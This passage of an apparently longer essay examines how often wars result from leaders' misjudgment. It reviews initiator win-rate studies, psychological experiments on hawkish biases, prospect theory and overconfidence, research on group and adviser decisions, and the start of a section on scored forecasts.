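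| 1983: Soviet leaders supposedly took Able Archer for an attack | They probably did not believe this | Peace held anyway | Yes. American and British intelligence records suggest more alarm than Miles found |

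## Counting wars: how often was the decision a mistake?

Historians usually study wars that were large or puzzling, so their cases cannot show what share of all wars came from error. Several scholars have tried to estimate that share by applying the same rule to every war on a long list. Many use data from the Correlates of War project, which lists conflicts between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

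The simplest way to judge whether starting a war was a mistake is to check whether the state that started it won. *Is War Rational?*, by Dan Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut, applies this test to 79 wars between 1815 and 1991 and finds that the initiator won 55 percent of them. The success rate fell from 73 percent in the 32 wars up to 1900 to 43 percent in the 47 wars after that. In the 23 wars since 1945, it was 33 percent.

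Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they take a defeat as a sign that the government misjudged. In their view, a success rate of two-thirds would suggest that governments mostly calculate well, while a rate of one-third would suggest that miscalculation and misperception dominate. They conclude that leaders are getting worse at deciding when to fight and are not learning from the results, since leaders start wars about as often as in 1920.

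### Who started it, and who won

These percentages depend on who counts as the initiator, and databases often differ on this. In one, the initiator is the state that first attacked in strength. In another, it is the state that took the first military action of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly choose the state that wanted to change the status quo. They count Egypt, Jordan and Syria as initiators that lost the Six-Day War of 1967, although Israel attacked first, and North Vietnam as an initiator that won the Vietnam War.

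The Correlates of War data list a winner for 17 of the wars since 1945, and the initiator won eight of them. Defining the initiator as the state that first attacked in strength changes the result in five of the 17, but the changes nearly cancel out, leaving initiators with nine victories. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the coding of individual wars, and the list is a poor guide to which governments misjudged. Lindley and Schildkraut also tried four other combinations of definitions. Initiators won between 38 and 53 percent of the wars after 1900, depending on the combination, and in every version they won a larger share before then.

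Much of the recent decline in initiators' win rate comes from wars that nobody clearly won. Between 1901 and 1945, initiators lost about 35 percent of their wars, and another 13 percent had no clear winner. Since 1945 they have lost 39 percent, and 28 percent have had no clear winner. The sample is also small. If initiators had an even chance of winning each war, they would still win eight or fewer of 23 about one time in ten.

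Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray found nearly the opposite trend in a 1994 study, which Lindley and Schildkraut discuss. Wang and Ray counted only wars involving great powers, but went back to 1495. Initiators won 56, 52 and 53 percent of wars in the first three centuries, then 74 percent in the nineteenth and 67 percent in the twentieth.

The two studies almost agree about the nineteenth century (74 and 73 percent), and both show a lower rate in the twentieth, but they differ on how far it fell. Wang and Ray's sample leaves out wars between smaller states, such as the Arab attack on Israel in 1948, Somalia's on Ethiopia in 1977 and Uganda's on Tanzania in 1978, all of which the attackers lost. The gap between the studies may therefore reflect which states were fighting more than how well their leaders judged.

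The sociologist Michael Mann (2023), in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, shows that initiators' success depends heavily on whom they attack. He breaks down an older count by Small and Singer, in which initiators won 34 of 49 wars between 1816 and 1965. Major powers that attacked minor ones won 17 times out of 18. Initiators won 14 wars and lost 7 when both sides were minor powers, and won 3 and lost 5 when both were major powers. Initiators will therefore have a high success rate in a period when strong states often attack weak ones, even if their leaders have no special talent for judgment.

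Mann also cites other counts. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that initiators won 56 times between 1816 and 1988 and lost or drew 47 times. The psychologist Ralph White, who looked only at the twentieth century, found that aggressors won 5 wars, lost 20 and drew 5. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, covered wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power, and found 46 victories, 45 defeats and 6 draws.

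| Count | Wars covered | Initiator did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Singer | 1816–1965 | 31% |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars, twentieth century | 33% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 1815–1991 | 45% |
| Reiter and Stam | 1816–1988 | 46% |
| Lebow | Wars involving great or rising powers since 1648 | 53% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 1901–1991 | 57% |
| White | Twentieth century | 83% |

For the twentieth century alone, estimates of the failure rate range from 33 to 83 percent, depending on which wars scholars include and which side they call the aggressor.

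### What a defeat shows

Even a perfect count of defeats would not measure how many decisions were mistakes, because reasonable gambles like those described earlier often fail. Suppose a government values victory at 10, defeat at −3 and peace at 0, and correctly estimates its chance of winning at 0.4. Attacking has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so the government attacks. Governments in this position would lose 60 percent of their wars.

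Misjudged wars can also end in victory. Suppose that defeat would cost 30 instead of 3, and that the government thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. It expects to gain 6 by attacking, but the true expected result is a loss of 6. It would still win three out of five such wars, and Lindley and Schildkraut would count each victory as a sound decision.

Lindley and Schildkraut consider two objections to their rule. The first is that luck decides some wars, but they answer that luck would not increasingly favour defenders over time. The second is that a state may gain from a war it expects to lose. Many historians think that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing he could not win militarily, because he hoped the war would lead to negotiations over land Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win outright.

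Both replies are reasonable, but neither accounts for the government in the first example, which wants to win and has good reason to accept poor odds. Success rates could also fall without any change in leaders' judgment if easy victories became rarer, which may well have happened. Mann points out that since 1945 international norms have protected the survival of states, so a strong state can no longer just absorb a weak one. A weak state that knows it would lose also has reason to make concessions instead of fighting, which leaves fewer one-sided wars to count.

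Lindley and Schildkraut also define miscalculation very broadly. Even the best possible calculation from incomplete information counts if the result is not what the government intended. This definition includes the reasonable gambles that bargaining theorists attribute to private information, so their total counts both errors that an adviser could have corrected and gambles that failed because of secrets nobody could have uncovered.

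Their data are more useful for studying one particular error, underrating the chance of outside intervention, which Levy thought was among the errors most likely to cause war. Outsiders joined the target's side in 9 of the 79 wars, and the initiator won only 22 percent of those. Initiators with at least three times their target's power won 72 percent of their wars when no outsiders joined on either side, but 25 percent of the eight in which outsiders did join. Attackers usually lost when outsiders helped the target, but an attacker who always assumed that nobody would do so would have been right in 70 of the 79 wars. Some of the nine attackers who did face intervention may therefore have made a sensible bet.

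Initiators' win rates also leave out the target's judgment. A war requires a target that fights instead of giving in, and the target may be the one making the mistake. Mann cites Van Evera's count of modern great powers overrun by an aggressor. In two cases the victim had done nothing to provoke the attack, and in six its own exaggerated fears had led it to provoke the aggressor.

### The wars that never happened

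All of these lists leave out the crises that governments settled without war. Mann notes that most conflicts between states end in negotiation or remain unresolved. The Inca, for example, usually made their neighbours submit by threatening them. Those neighbours may have judged their chances very well, but a list of wars does not include their decisions to submit.

Suppose 100 governments each consider an attack that is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent, and the true chance is 40 percent. Eighty estimate it correctly and stay at peace. The other 20 think it is 60 percent and attack. All 20 wars are mistakes, although only a fifth of the governments made one. A list of wars therefore exaggerates how often leaders misjudge, because leaders who overrate their chances are more likely to go to war. Lindley and Schildkraut suggest that rationality has become rare in the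 world, but their data could not show this even if every lost war were a mistake.

Error caused every war in this example, so the list would not exaggerate how many *wars* came from error, but it could not show that error caused them. To find out whether an error makes war more likely, researchers have to look for it in peaceful crises too. If leaders were overconfident in 80 percent of crises that led to war and 80 percent of those that did not, overconfidence would not explain why only some led to war. Lebow admits that his data leave out what he calls "non-wars", in which an unfavourable balance of power may have deterred an attack. The lists also omit errors that prevented wars, as Arthur Stein warned.

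### Costs and motives

Mann argues in *On Wars* (2023) that most wars have been irrational in their means, their ends or both. His evidence covers the Roman Republic, imperial China, Japan, Europe, Latin America and the United States. In China's Song dynasties, the first emperor's successors started six offensive wars, winning one, drawing one and losing four. In Latin America after independence, states that started wars won two and lost six, and all eight leaders responsible lost office because of the war.

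The Latin American cases are better evidence of misjudgment than most, because the leaders themselves suffered the consequences. Mann thinks later rulers there learned from this and started fewer wars. Elsewhere he relies heavily on win rates, which he averages to about 50 percent, and asks who would start a war at those odds. The government in the earlier example would rightly start one.

His stronger argument, about ends, is that war is certain to kill people and that far more people lost than gained in the wars he surveyed. His exceptions are mainly attacks by strong states on much weaker ones, and wars of self-defence with a reasonable chance of success. In a later essay for New Left Review, he extends the argument to Ukraine and Gaza.

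This is a good reason to condemn most wars, but it does not show that rulers misjudged them. Mann himself stresses that rulers gamble with other people's lives, and a better forecast will not stop a leader who gains from a war while others suffer. His total therefore includes many wars that clearer judgment would not have prevented. He does identify one habit that clearer judgment might correct. People who believe their cause is just tend to think that they "should" win, confusing deserving victory with being likely to achieve it.

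Lebow asked what the initiators wanted. He coded 107 motives for 94 wars:

- standing, meaning a state's rank among other states: 62;
- security: 19;
- revenge: 11;
- material interest: 8;
- other motives: 7.

He says that he chose other motives over standing whenever he could, because he was trying to show that standing matters. But his coding is one scholar's reading of sources that often allow several. For example, he thinks Germany and Austria fought mainly for standing in 1914, but he also coded security because so many others disagree.

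If the coding is roughly right, it limits how many wars can be pure spirals, in which both sides want only security. The initiator was seeking security in at most about a fifth of the wars, and in some of those it was also seeking standing. This fits Kydd's view that such spirals are a small share of conflicts. The limit is not strict, because fear may have shaped the rivalry long before anyone attacked, and Lebow notes that his data contain little information about the motives of the states under attack.

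The importance of standing makes defeats harder to interpret. Lebow treats the initiators' poor record as evidence against rational theories of war. But he also says leaders who seek honour may care more about facing a challenge than about winning. If so, some of those who lost would have fought even if they had expected to lose. He answers that honour and anger also make leaders careless about risk, which he has found in detailed studies of several wars, including the First World War. He does not know how common this is across the whole list, and says it would take extensive research to find out.

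### Many wars or many deaths

Counting each war once gives a border clash the same weight as a world war. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger found that the 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths over the past two centuries. He set out to explain why those wars were so much worse than the rest.

He proposed that different causes produce different kinds of war. Fighting soon settles a disagreement about who is stronger, but it does not remove a fear of decline. To test this, he measured how much the two sides' relative power had changed in the ten years before each of 103 wars, assuming that a large change would make at least one side worry about the future.

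The results support Weisiger. His model predicts that after a small change in relative power, a typical war lasts less than two months and about 6 percent of wars last more than a year. After a large change, it predicts that a typical war lasts about half a year and more than a third last more than a year. The predicted share of wars that kill more than 100,000 soldiers rises from under 1 percent to about 10 percent. Weisiger acknowledges that the measure is crude. It misses Britain's fear of Russia before the Crimean War, and it gives a high score to a Central American war in which he found no clear sign that anyone feared decline.

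These findings suggest that mutual optimism could explain many wars without explaining most of the deaths. But the wars that Weisiger attributes to commitment problems also involved serious misperceptions. In some of the worst, the attacker misread its rival's intentions. The rival, which had not planned what the attacker feared, then concluded that the attacker was aggressive by nature and refused to negotiate. In the 1860s Paraguay attacked Argentina and Brazil because it feared their rise. In Weisiger's account, Paraguay was right about Argentina but wrong about Brazil, and it was Brazil that refused to negotiate. Paraguay probably lost more than half its population in the war.

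Lebow offers a different explanation for the deadliest wars. He lists nine since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers, and the initiators lost all of them except the War of the Austrian Succession, which Prussia won. He blames six of the nine on miscalculated escalation, in which the initiator expected a short, local war and got a wide one. His explanation is compatible with Weisiger's, since he explains why the wars spread and Weisiger explains why nobody could end them.

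A total weighted by deaths would depend mostly on the verdicts for the two world wars, which account for about 79 percent of the military deaths in Lindley and Schildkraut's 79 wars. According to the previous section, better judgment would probably have prevented the first but not the second. Changing either verdict would greatly change the total.

### A standard that most governments pass

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time. They judge a decision by how the government made it, regardless of how it turned out. In their view, a policy is rational if it is based on a credible theory of how the world works and results from deliberation. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence, but it does not have to be true. Deliberation requires open debate in which nobody lies, coerces others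 or withholds information, although one person may make the final choice if the debate does not settle the matter.

They examine ten decisions that many people have called irrational and conclude that all ten were rational, but find four others that were not. According to the historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023), the rational decisions include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the main irrational one is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, because its supporters shut down the debate. The book also defends Russia's invasion of Ukraine as rational, which brings the count to eleven rational decisions and four irrational ones. They chose these cases for their difficulty, so the proportion is not an estimate for all states. They argue that if even the notorious decisions were rational, ordinary ones surely are too.

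The argument works only if the notorious decisions pass the test. Matt Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, finds the case studies too thin to show this. On the American escalation in Vietnam, the book reports that advisers met President Johnson but gives almost no detail about what they discussed. On Ukraine, it says little about the evidence that officials kept bad news from Putin. Roberts, who is more sympathetic, also doubts that there was much deliberation before Putin's decision. He adds that careful leaders can fail the test if, like Stalin, they deliberate mostly in their own heads.

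Critics also think the standard is too easy to meet. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column calls it "a low bar", noting that even the theory behind NATO expansion, which Mearsheimer strongly opposed, counts as credible. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that the book misrepresents psychologists, who often revise particular assumptions about how people reason without rejecting rationality altogether. In *Essence of Decision Making* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo, 2023), an exchange with one of their critics, Mearsheimer and Rosato fairly object that her review never offers its own definition of rationality.

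Even if the book is right, its total does not show how many wars better judgment could have prevented. A credible theory can be false, and a reasonable error can still be decisive in starting a war, as Stalin and Kim Il Sung's probably was in June 1950. A government can reach a correct conclusion after a rigged debate. Scholars can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same decision. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union passes the test of credible theory and deliberation but fails the test of victory. The invasion of Iraq fails the test of deliberation, although the United States quickly won the military victory it had planned for.

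### From failed wars to decisive errors

Estimating a range for the share of wars that came from error requires two assumptions that are not in the counts: how often governments win the wars they start when they judge well, and how often they win when they misjudge. If those rates are 70 and 40 percent, Lindley and Schildkraut's overall success rate of 55 percent implies that half of the decisions were misjudged. With the 40 percent rate held fixed, the misjudged share falls to 25 percent if governments that judge well win only 60 percent of their wars, and rises to about 63 percent if they win 80 percent. If they win only 55 percent, there need not have been any misjudgment.

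The other assumption is how many misjudged wars would have happened anyway. Correcting the error would probably have kept the peace in three of the nine cases above that involved a probable error, and possibly in two more. Those cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that perhaps a third to a half of misjudgments are decisive. Applying those fractions to the range of 25 to 63 percent implies that the initiator's error was decisive in about 8 to 31 percent of wars.

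Errors by the target would add to this, but nobody has counted them systematically. The counts are therefore consistent with mistaken decisions in anywhere from about a tenth to half of all wars. The lower end depends on cases such as Korea in June 1950, because the win rates alone would be possible even if no leader had misjudged anything.

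## Experiments on bias in conflict decisions

Experiments are the most direct test of whether an error changes a decision, because the historical record cannot show what the Kaiser would have done in July 1914 with better information. An experimenter can give hundreds of people the same decision, change one detail for half of them, and compare the two groups' choices. However, the decisions are imaginary, and the participants rarely work in government.

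The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon made the best-known claim about what such research implies for war. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they listed the biases that psychologists had found over the previous few decades and noticed that nearly all of them favour hawks, meaning people who are suspicious of an adversary and ready to use force. They argue that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, biases will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

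| Bias | What people tend to do | Example in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Overrate their own abilities and prospects | Two governments each expect to win the same war |
| Illusion of control | Overrate how far the outcome depends on what they do | A general trusts a plan that works only if the enemy reacts as expected |
| Blaming character over circumstance (the fundamental attribution error) | Explain what others do by their nature and overlook the pressures on them | A government takes a frightened rival's mobilization for ambition |
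| Illusion of transparency | Think others can see their thoughts and motives | A government with peaceful aims sees no need to reassure its neighbour |
| Loss aversion | Mind a loss more than they value an equal gain | Each side thinks it is giving up more in an equal arms cut |
| Risk-seeking to avoid a loss | Gamble on a worse loss to escape a certain one | A government that is losing a war fights on against long odds |
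| Pseudo-certainty | Treat something that might happen as though it will | A government keeps a buffer zone for the next war, though returning it might prevent that war |
| Reactive devaluation | Mark down an offer because an opponent made it | A government rejects terms from its enemy that it would have accepted from a mediator |

### Where the list comes from

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that were not about conflict. In a survey of university professors, 94 percent thought they taught better than the average at their institution. People who start small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, but only about a third succeed. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They took an essay as a sign of the writer's own opinion almost as much when they knew someone else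 had chosen the side as when they thought the writer had chosen it.

Israeli Jews liked an actual Israeli peace plan less when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it. Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. Such a belief is hard to correct with evidence, because people who hold it take a hostile act as confirmation that the adversary is bad and a friendly act as a sign only that it had no choice.

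Warning people about the attribution error may not reduce it. Students who had learned about the error still made it, and in *Willing to War* (Hodder 2007), Renshon mentions an experiment in which making people more aware of the error strengthened it. Thinking harder can also backfire. Participants in a computer game who first spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of them and more confident that their suspicions were right.

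Kahneman and Renshon say that psychology cannot supply a theory of war and that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any particular decision. They offer their list of biases as patterns for historians to look for in the records. They note that the biases may vary between cultures, since one study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese participants than among Canadians. Renshon told Hodder that he did not consider biases the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

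### Prospect theory

Three of the biases in the table (loss aversion, risk-seeking and pseudo-certainty) come from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people care about gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, whereas economists had usually assumed that people care about how much they end up with.

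People weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In one classroom experiment, researchers gave half the students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would take in exchange for it. The average answer was $7.12. Students without a mug, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.50. Most people also refuse a coin toss that would either cost them $100 or win them $200.

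People also take different risks with losses than with gains. Most prefer a certain gain of $850 to a 90 percent chance of gaining $1,000, but prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900. One reason is that losing $1,000 does not feel much worse than losing $900. Another is that people give extra weight to certainty. People playing Russian roulette would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, although both reduce the chance of death by the same amount.

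Suppose a government can either make a concession that loses it 40 or fight a war in which it has an 80 percent chance of losing 60 and a 20 percent chance of losing nothing. Its average loss from war would be 48, so a government that went by the average would concede. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used students' choices between gambles to estimate how far people depart from such averages. By their estimates, a loss of 60 feels about 1.43 times as bad as a loss of 40, rather than 1.5 times, and people treat an 80 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 67 percent. War would therefore feel about 0.67 × 1.43 = 0.96 times as bad as the concession, and a government that weighed losses this way would fight.

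With these stakes, a government that goes by the average fights whenever its chance of defeat is below two in three, and the biased one fights whenever it is below about five in six. The bias therefore changes the decision only when the chance lies between those two figures, because both governments fight at lower chances of defeat and concede at higher ones. Experiments have established that the bias exists, but they cannot measure how often real governments face odds in that range.

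Kahneman and Renshon point out that a rational person can like or dislike risk as long as they are consistent, so a willingness to gamble is not an error in itself. People become inconsistent when their reference point changes, because they gamble when they think of a choice as a loss and avoid risk when they think of the same choice as a gain.

Both sides in a dispute can also see themselves as facing a loss, because they have different reference points. Suppose B captures a province from A. People adjust to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly, so B soon thinks of the province as its own while A still regards it as stolen. B will then take large risks to keep it, and A will take large risks to get it back.

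Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated pseudo-certainty with a two-stage game. Players had a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage, where they could have a certain $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 percent chose the $30. Overall, the choice was between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and when other people saw it in that form, 58 percent preferred the $45. The players in the two-stage game had treated the $30 as certain, overlooking the chance that they would never reach the second stage.

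Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over whether to give Egypt back the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. The Sinai would certainly be useful if there was another war, and Israeli hawks dwelt on this. They gave less thought to whether returning it would make another war less likely. Israel did return the Sinai, and the two countries have been at peace since.

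### Biases that favour caution

Econlib objects that Kahneman and Renshon should have asked whether each bias on their list could also favour doves. Several could. A war of choice, like the coin toss that most people refuse, is a gamble that might bring a gain or a loss. Loss aversion should therefore make a contented government reluctant to start a war, even one with good odds. People also tend to stick with what they already have, which should favour peace when a country is already at peace.

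Kahneman and Renshon concede some of this. They acknowledge that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as battles, and that it would have been right to blame Hitler's behavior on his character rather than his circumstances.

The biases do not all push leaders toward the same decision. Prospect theory, for example, predicts caution from governments satisfied with their position and recklessness from those that think they are losing. This fits Jervis's view that states mostly go to war because they fear what will happen if they don't, as Japan did in 1941. However, the theory does not specify what a leader will use as a reference point, so a historian who chooses one after the event can make almost any decision fit.

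### Overconfidence in a wargame

In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues directly tested the link between overconfidence and attack. They asked 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, to predict how they would rank in the group. The players then led imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds, against opponents they did not know. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. Military spending and luck decided the battles. According to a New Scientist report quoted by Daily Kos, players earned $10 if they ended up richest or defeated their opponent in war.

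According to the same report on Innovation Principles (2006), players who made unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves 60th out of 200 on average, and those who avoided war had ranked themselves 75th. The average rank has to be about 100, so the peaceful players were overconfident too, though less so. Players with the highest expectations tended to get the worst results.

The difference of 15 places is suggestive, but the experimenters measured confidence rather than assigning it at random. Some people may enjoy fighting, which could make them both boastful and aggressive. A stronger test would be to raise the confidence of randomly chosen players, for example with false praise, and see whether they attacked more. Kahneman and Renshon add that the effect was statistically significant only among men. The stakes were also tiny, and a player who attacks on a whim for $10 might be much more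 careful with an army.

### Can overconfidence pay?

Johnson has since argued that overconfidence can be useful, even though it makes fighting more frequent and more damaging. In *The evolution of overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler describe how it might increase ambition, persistence and the credibility of bluffs. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) find that overconfidence gives simulated states an advantage in war. One reason is that a state that judges its strength accurately but attacks only when it is far stronger misses wars it would have won.

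Suppose two states can each claim a prize worth 10. If both claim it, they fight, and each loses 5 in the fighting, whoever wins. State A would win with a probability of 0.4, and its rival contests the claim half the time. If A claims the prize, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 5) = 4.5. If A claims only when it thinks it is stronger, judging its strength accurately would leave it with nothing, while overconfidence would lead it to claim the prize and gain 4.5 on average.

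But a state that judged its chances accurately and did this calculation would also claim the prize. Overconfidence helps here only because it makes up for a poor rule about when to act. The benefit also disappears if the rival is equally overconfident and always contests the claim, because A then expects 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1. In some cases, though, nothing may be able to replace real confidence, since a rival may fear a sincere fanatic more than someone who is bluffing.

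Johnson's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that overconfidence causes wars. It suggests why the bias might persist and why a leader who has benefited from it would not want to lose it. The wargame does not support his argument, since the most confident players did worst, but six rounds may be too few for the benefits of boldness to appear.

### Groups are no cure

Leaders usually make decisions with other people, and a group can correct its members' mistakes when those mistakes are independent. If five advisers each misjudge the cost of a war by about 20 percent, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be wrong by only about 9 percent. If all five underestimate the cost by 20 percent, averaging their estimates does not reduce the error.

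In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on how groups are affected by reactive devaluation, risk-seeking to avoid losses, and the intentionality bias, which is a readiness to believe that harm was intended. Groups were as biased as individuals, and neither having a leader nor deciding as equals reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea". In the same article, Joshua Kertzer said that group discussion would probably not curb Putin's appetite for risk after his early failures in Ukraine.

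The groups in these experiments were made up of research participants, whereas a cabinet has intelligence reports, staff and months to think, and its members have careers to protect and a leader to please. The experiments show that discussion alone does not remove these biases, but they do not rule out that a group with a better procedure could remove them.

### Are officials any different?

Experience removes some biases in some settings. People who had traded sports memorabilia for years were much less reluctant to part with things than the students with mugs were. But professional financial analysts making predictions in their own field were as overconfident as students.

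For politics, the broadest evidence is Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, which gathers experiments conducted on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses to the same experimental change showed a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that political scientists exaggerate the gap in how elites and the public make decisions. Much of the difference in their opinions comes from elites' demographic characteristics, such as age and education, rather than their knowledge. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result survived many robustness tests.

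Officials and citizens may differ even when an experiment finds no significant difference between them, because few officials take part in experiments and small samples can miss moderate differences. Suppose an experiment includes 100 officials and 1,000 citizens, and a hostile description of a rival raises support for force by 20 percentage points among citizens but only 10 among officials. The experiment would find a statistically significant difference between the groups only about one time in six. We can reasonably conclude that officials have many of the same biases as other people, but they could still be noticeably less biased on average. Officials are also overconfident when they estimate the probability of events, as shown by scoring their estimates against what happened.

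Even an exact measure of bias among officials would not show how many wars it causes. Suppose that 40 percent of officials choose force in an imaginary crisis, and that this falls to 30 percent when the experimenter removes the source of the bias. If the bias never makes anyone more peaceful, it was decisive for a quarter of those who chose force. No other kind of evidence measures decisive error so directly, but the figure applies only to that imaginary crisis. If the experimenter makes force look hopeless or obviously necessary, nearly everyone will choose the same thing with or without the bias.

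### Experiments in which fighting makes sense

Other experiments draw on bargaining theory. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek tested whether a commitment problem is enough to cause fighting. Players fought more when he introduced one and changed nothing else. Players with and without the commitment problem presumably had the same biases on average, so bias alone cannot explain the increase. This is useful support for Powell's theory because historians can seldom find cases that differ only in whether governments could trust each other to keep a bargain.

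A game used in Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel's *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (2025) shows that private information can also produce a great deal of fighting without any error. A threatened state is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and only it knows which. It can concede and lose 10, or escalate. If it escalates, its opponent can back down and lose 10, or fight. The threatened state wins the fight if it is strong and loses if it is weak. In one version, the winner gains 15 and the loser loses 15.

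A strong state should always escalate. The best strategy for a weak state is to bluff one time in five, and the best strategy for the opponent is to fight 80 percent of the time. To see why, consider each side's alternatives:

- A weak state that bluffs expects 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 10 = −10, the same as if it conceded.
- When the opponent sees an escalation, there is a five in six chance that the state is strong. Fighting is therefore worth 5/6 × (−15) + 1/6 × 15 = −10, the same as backing down.

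Neither player can do better by changing its strategy. Players who followed these strategies perfectly would fight in 48 percent of crises, and the opponent would lose five out of six of those fights without making a mistake. However, the game leaves out compromise, and in this version the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. The game therefore helps explain why states call each other's bluffs, but not why they fail to find a settlement that would spare both the costs of war.

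Kim and colleagues ran four versions of the game with participants from the subject pools of two Californian universities. The participants did not follow the perfect strategies, and a model that assumed they would predicted their behaviour worse than one in which weak states and opponents decided by tossing a coin. A model in which players tend to choose the better option but vary in how they judge it predicted their behaviour much better.

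Some participants played alone and others in teams of five that decided by majority vote. Teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to what the other side was doing. This seems to conflict with Kertzer and colleagues' finding that groups are no less biased, but the tasks were different. In the crisis game, one option usually has a higher payoff, and team members voted independently and at the same time. A team therefore chooses the better option as long as three members recognize it. Voting cannot correct a bias that most members share, such as a readiness to believe that a rival meant harm.

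The voting rule also made a significant difference. Some teams decided by majority, while others fought unless all five members voted against fighting. If each member independently has a 20 percent chance of voting to fight, a team will fight about 6 percent of the time under majority rule and about 67 percent of the time if peace requires a unanimous vote. In practice, people adjust their votes to the rule and to what they expect from their opponents. But the example shows how a change in the voting rule can make a government much more or less warlike even if its members' beliefs stay the same.

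### Hawkish advisers and experienced leaders

Presidents do not put decisions to a vote, so their advisers' influence depends on whether they listen. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied this using archival records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, including all available National Security Council records. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from their background and career, and coded more than 2,500 decisions on a scale from cooperation to conflict.

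Advisers gave the kind of advice their backgrounds predicted, and presidents chose more conflictual policies when hawks dominated the discussion, even after Jost and colleagues accounted for how hawkish the president was. The study was not an experiment, so a president who already expected to fight might have invited more hawks. Presidents do sometimes choose advisers for their views. Lyndon Johnson shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues checked several ways such choices could have produced the result, and they still found it.

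The finding makes it more plausible that better advice could change what leaders do. It does not establish Kahneman and Renshon's claim that leaders give hawks more credit than they deserve. A test of that claim would have to determine whether adding a hawk to a meeting moves the decision further than adding an equally committed dove. It would also have to determine which of them was right, because hawkish advice is not necessarily biased. In 1938, for example, the hawks had the better argument.

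Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, examines what happens when leaders know less than their advisers. She argues that experienced advisers bring their own biases, especially overconfidence, and that a leader needs experience to keep these in check. Leaders who know foreign policy can tell what is missing from a briefing and what to ask about it. They can more easily get a range of views, and are less drawn to policies that merely look certain. The experience has to be in the right field because expertise transfers badly, as when chess masters lose their advantage if the pieces are arranged at random.

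She compares the two American wars against Iraq, in 1991 and 2003, because many of the same advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, held senior posts under both presidents. In her account, George H. W. Bush's long experience of foreign policy restrained his advisers' biases, while his son's inexperience made them worse.

Two wars are too few to test Saunders's argument conclusively, and they differed in other ways. The first President Bush wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, a much simpler task than replacing its government, and the second was deciding soon after the attacks of September 2001. Both presidents also went to war. Saunders's argument is mainly about how well leaders recognize and reduce a policy's risks, so a more experienced president in 2003 might have called off the invasion or gone ahead with a better plan for the occupation.

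## Scored forecasts and intelligence records

Leaders and their advisers rely on estimates, such as how likely an attack is to succeed or an ally is to join in. If they state these estimates as probabilities, researchers can later check them against what happened.

A single failed prediction proves very little. But if a general makes a hundred predictions, gives each a 90 percent chance, and only 57 come true, he can't blame luck. If 90 percent had been the right figure each time and the outcomes had been independent, the chance of fewer than 80 coming true would be less than one in a thousand.

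Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. For example, when well-calibrated people call statements 90 percent likely, about 90 percent of those statements are true. The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between each statement's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

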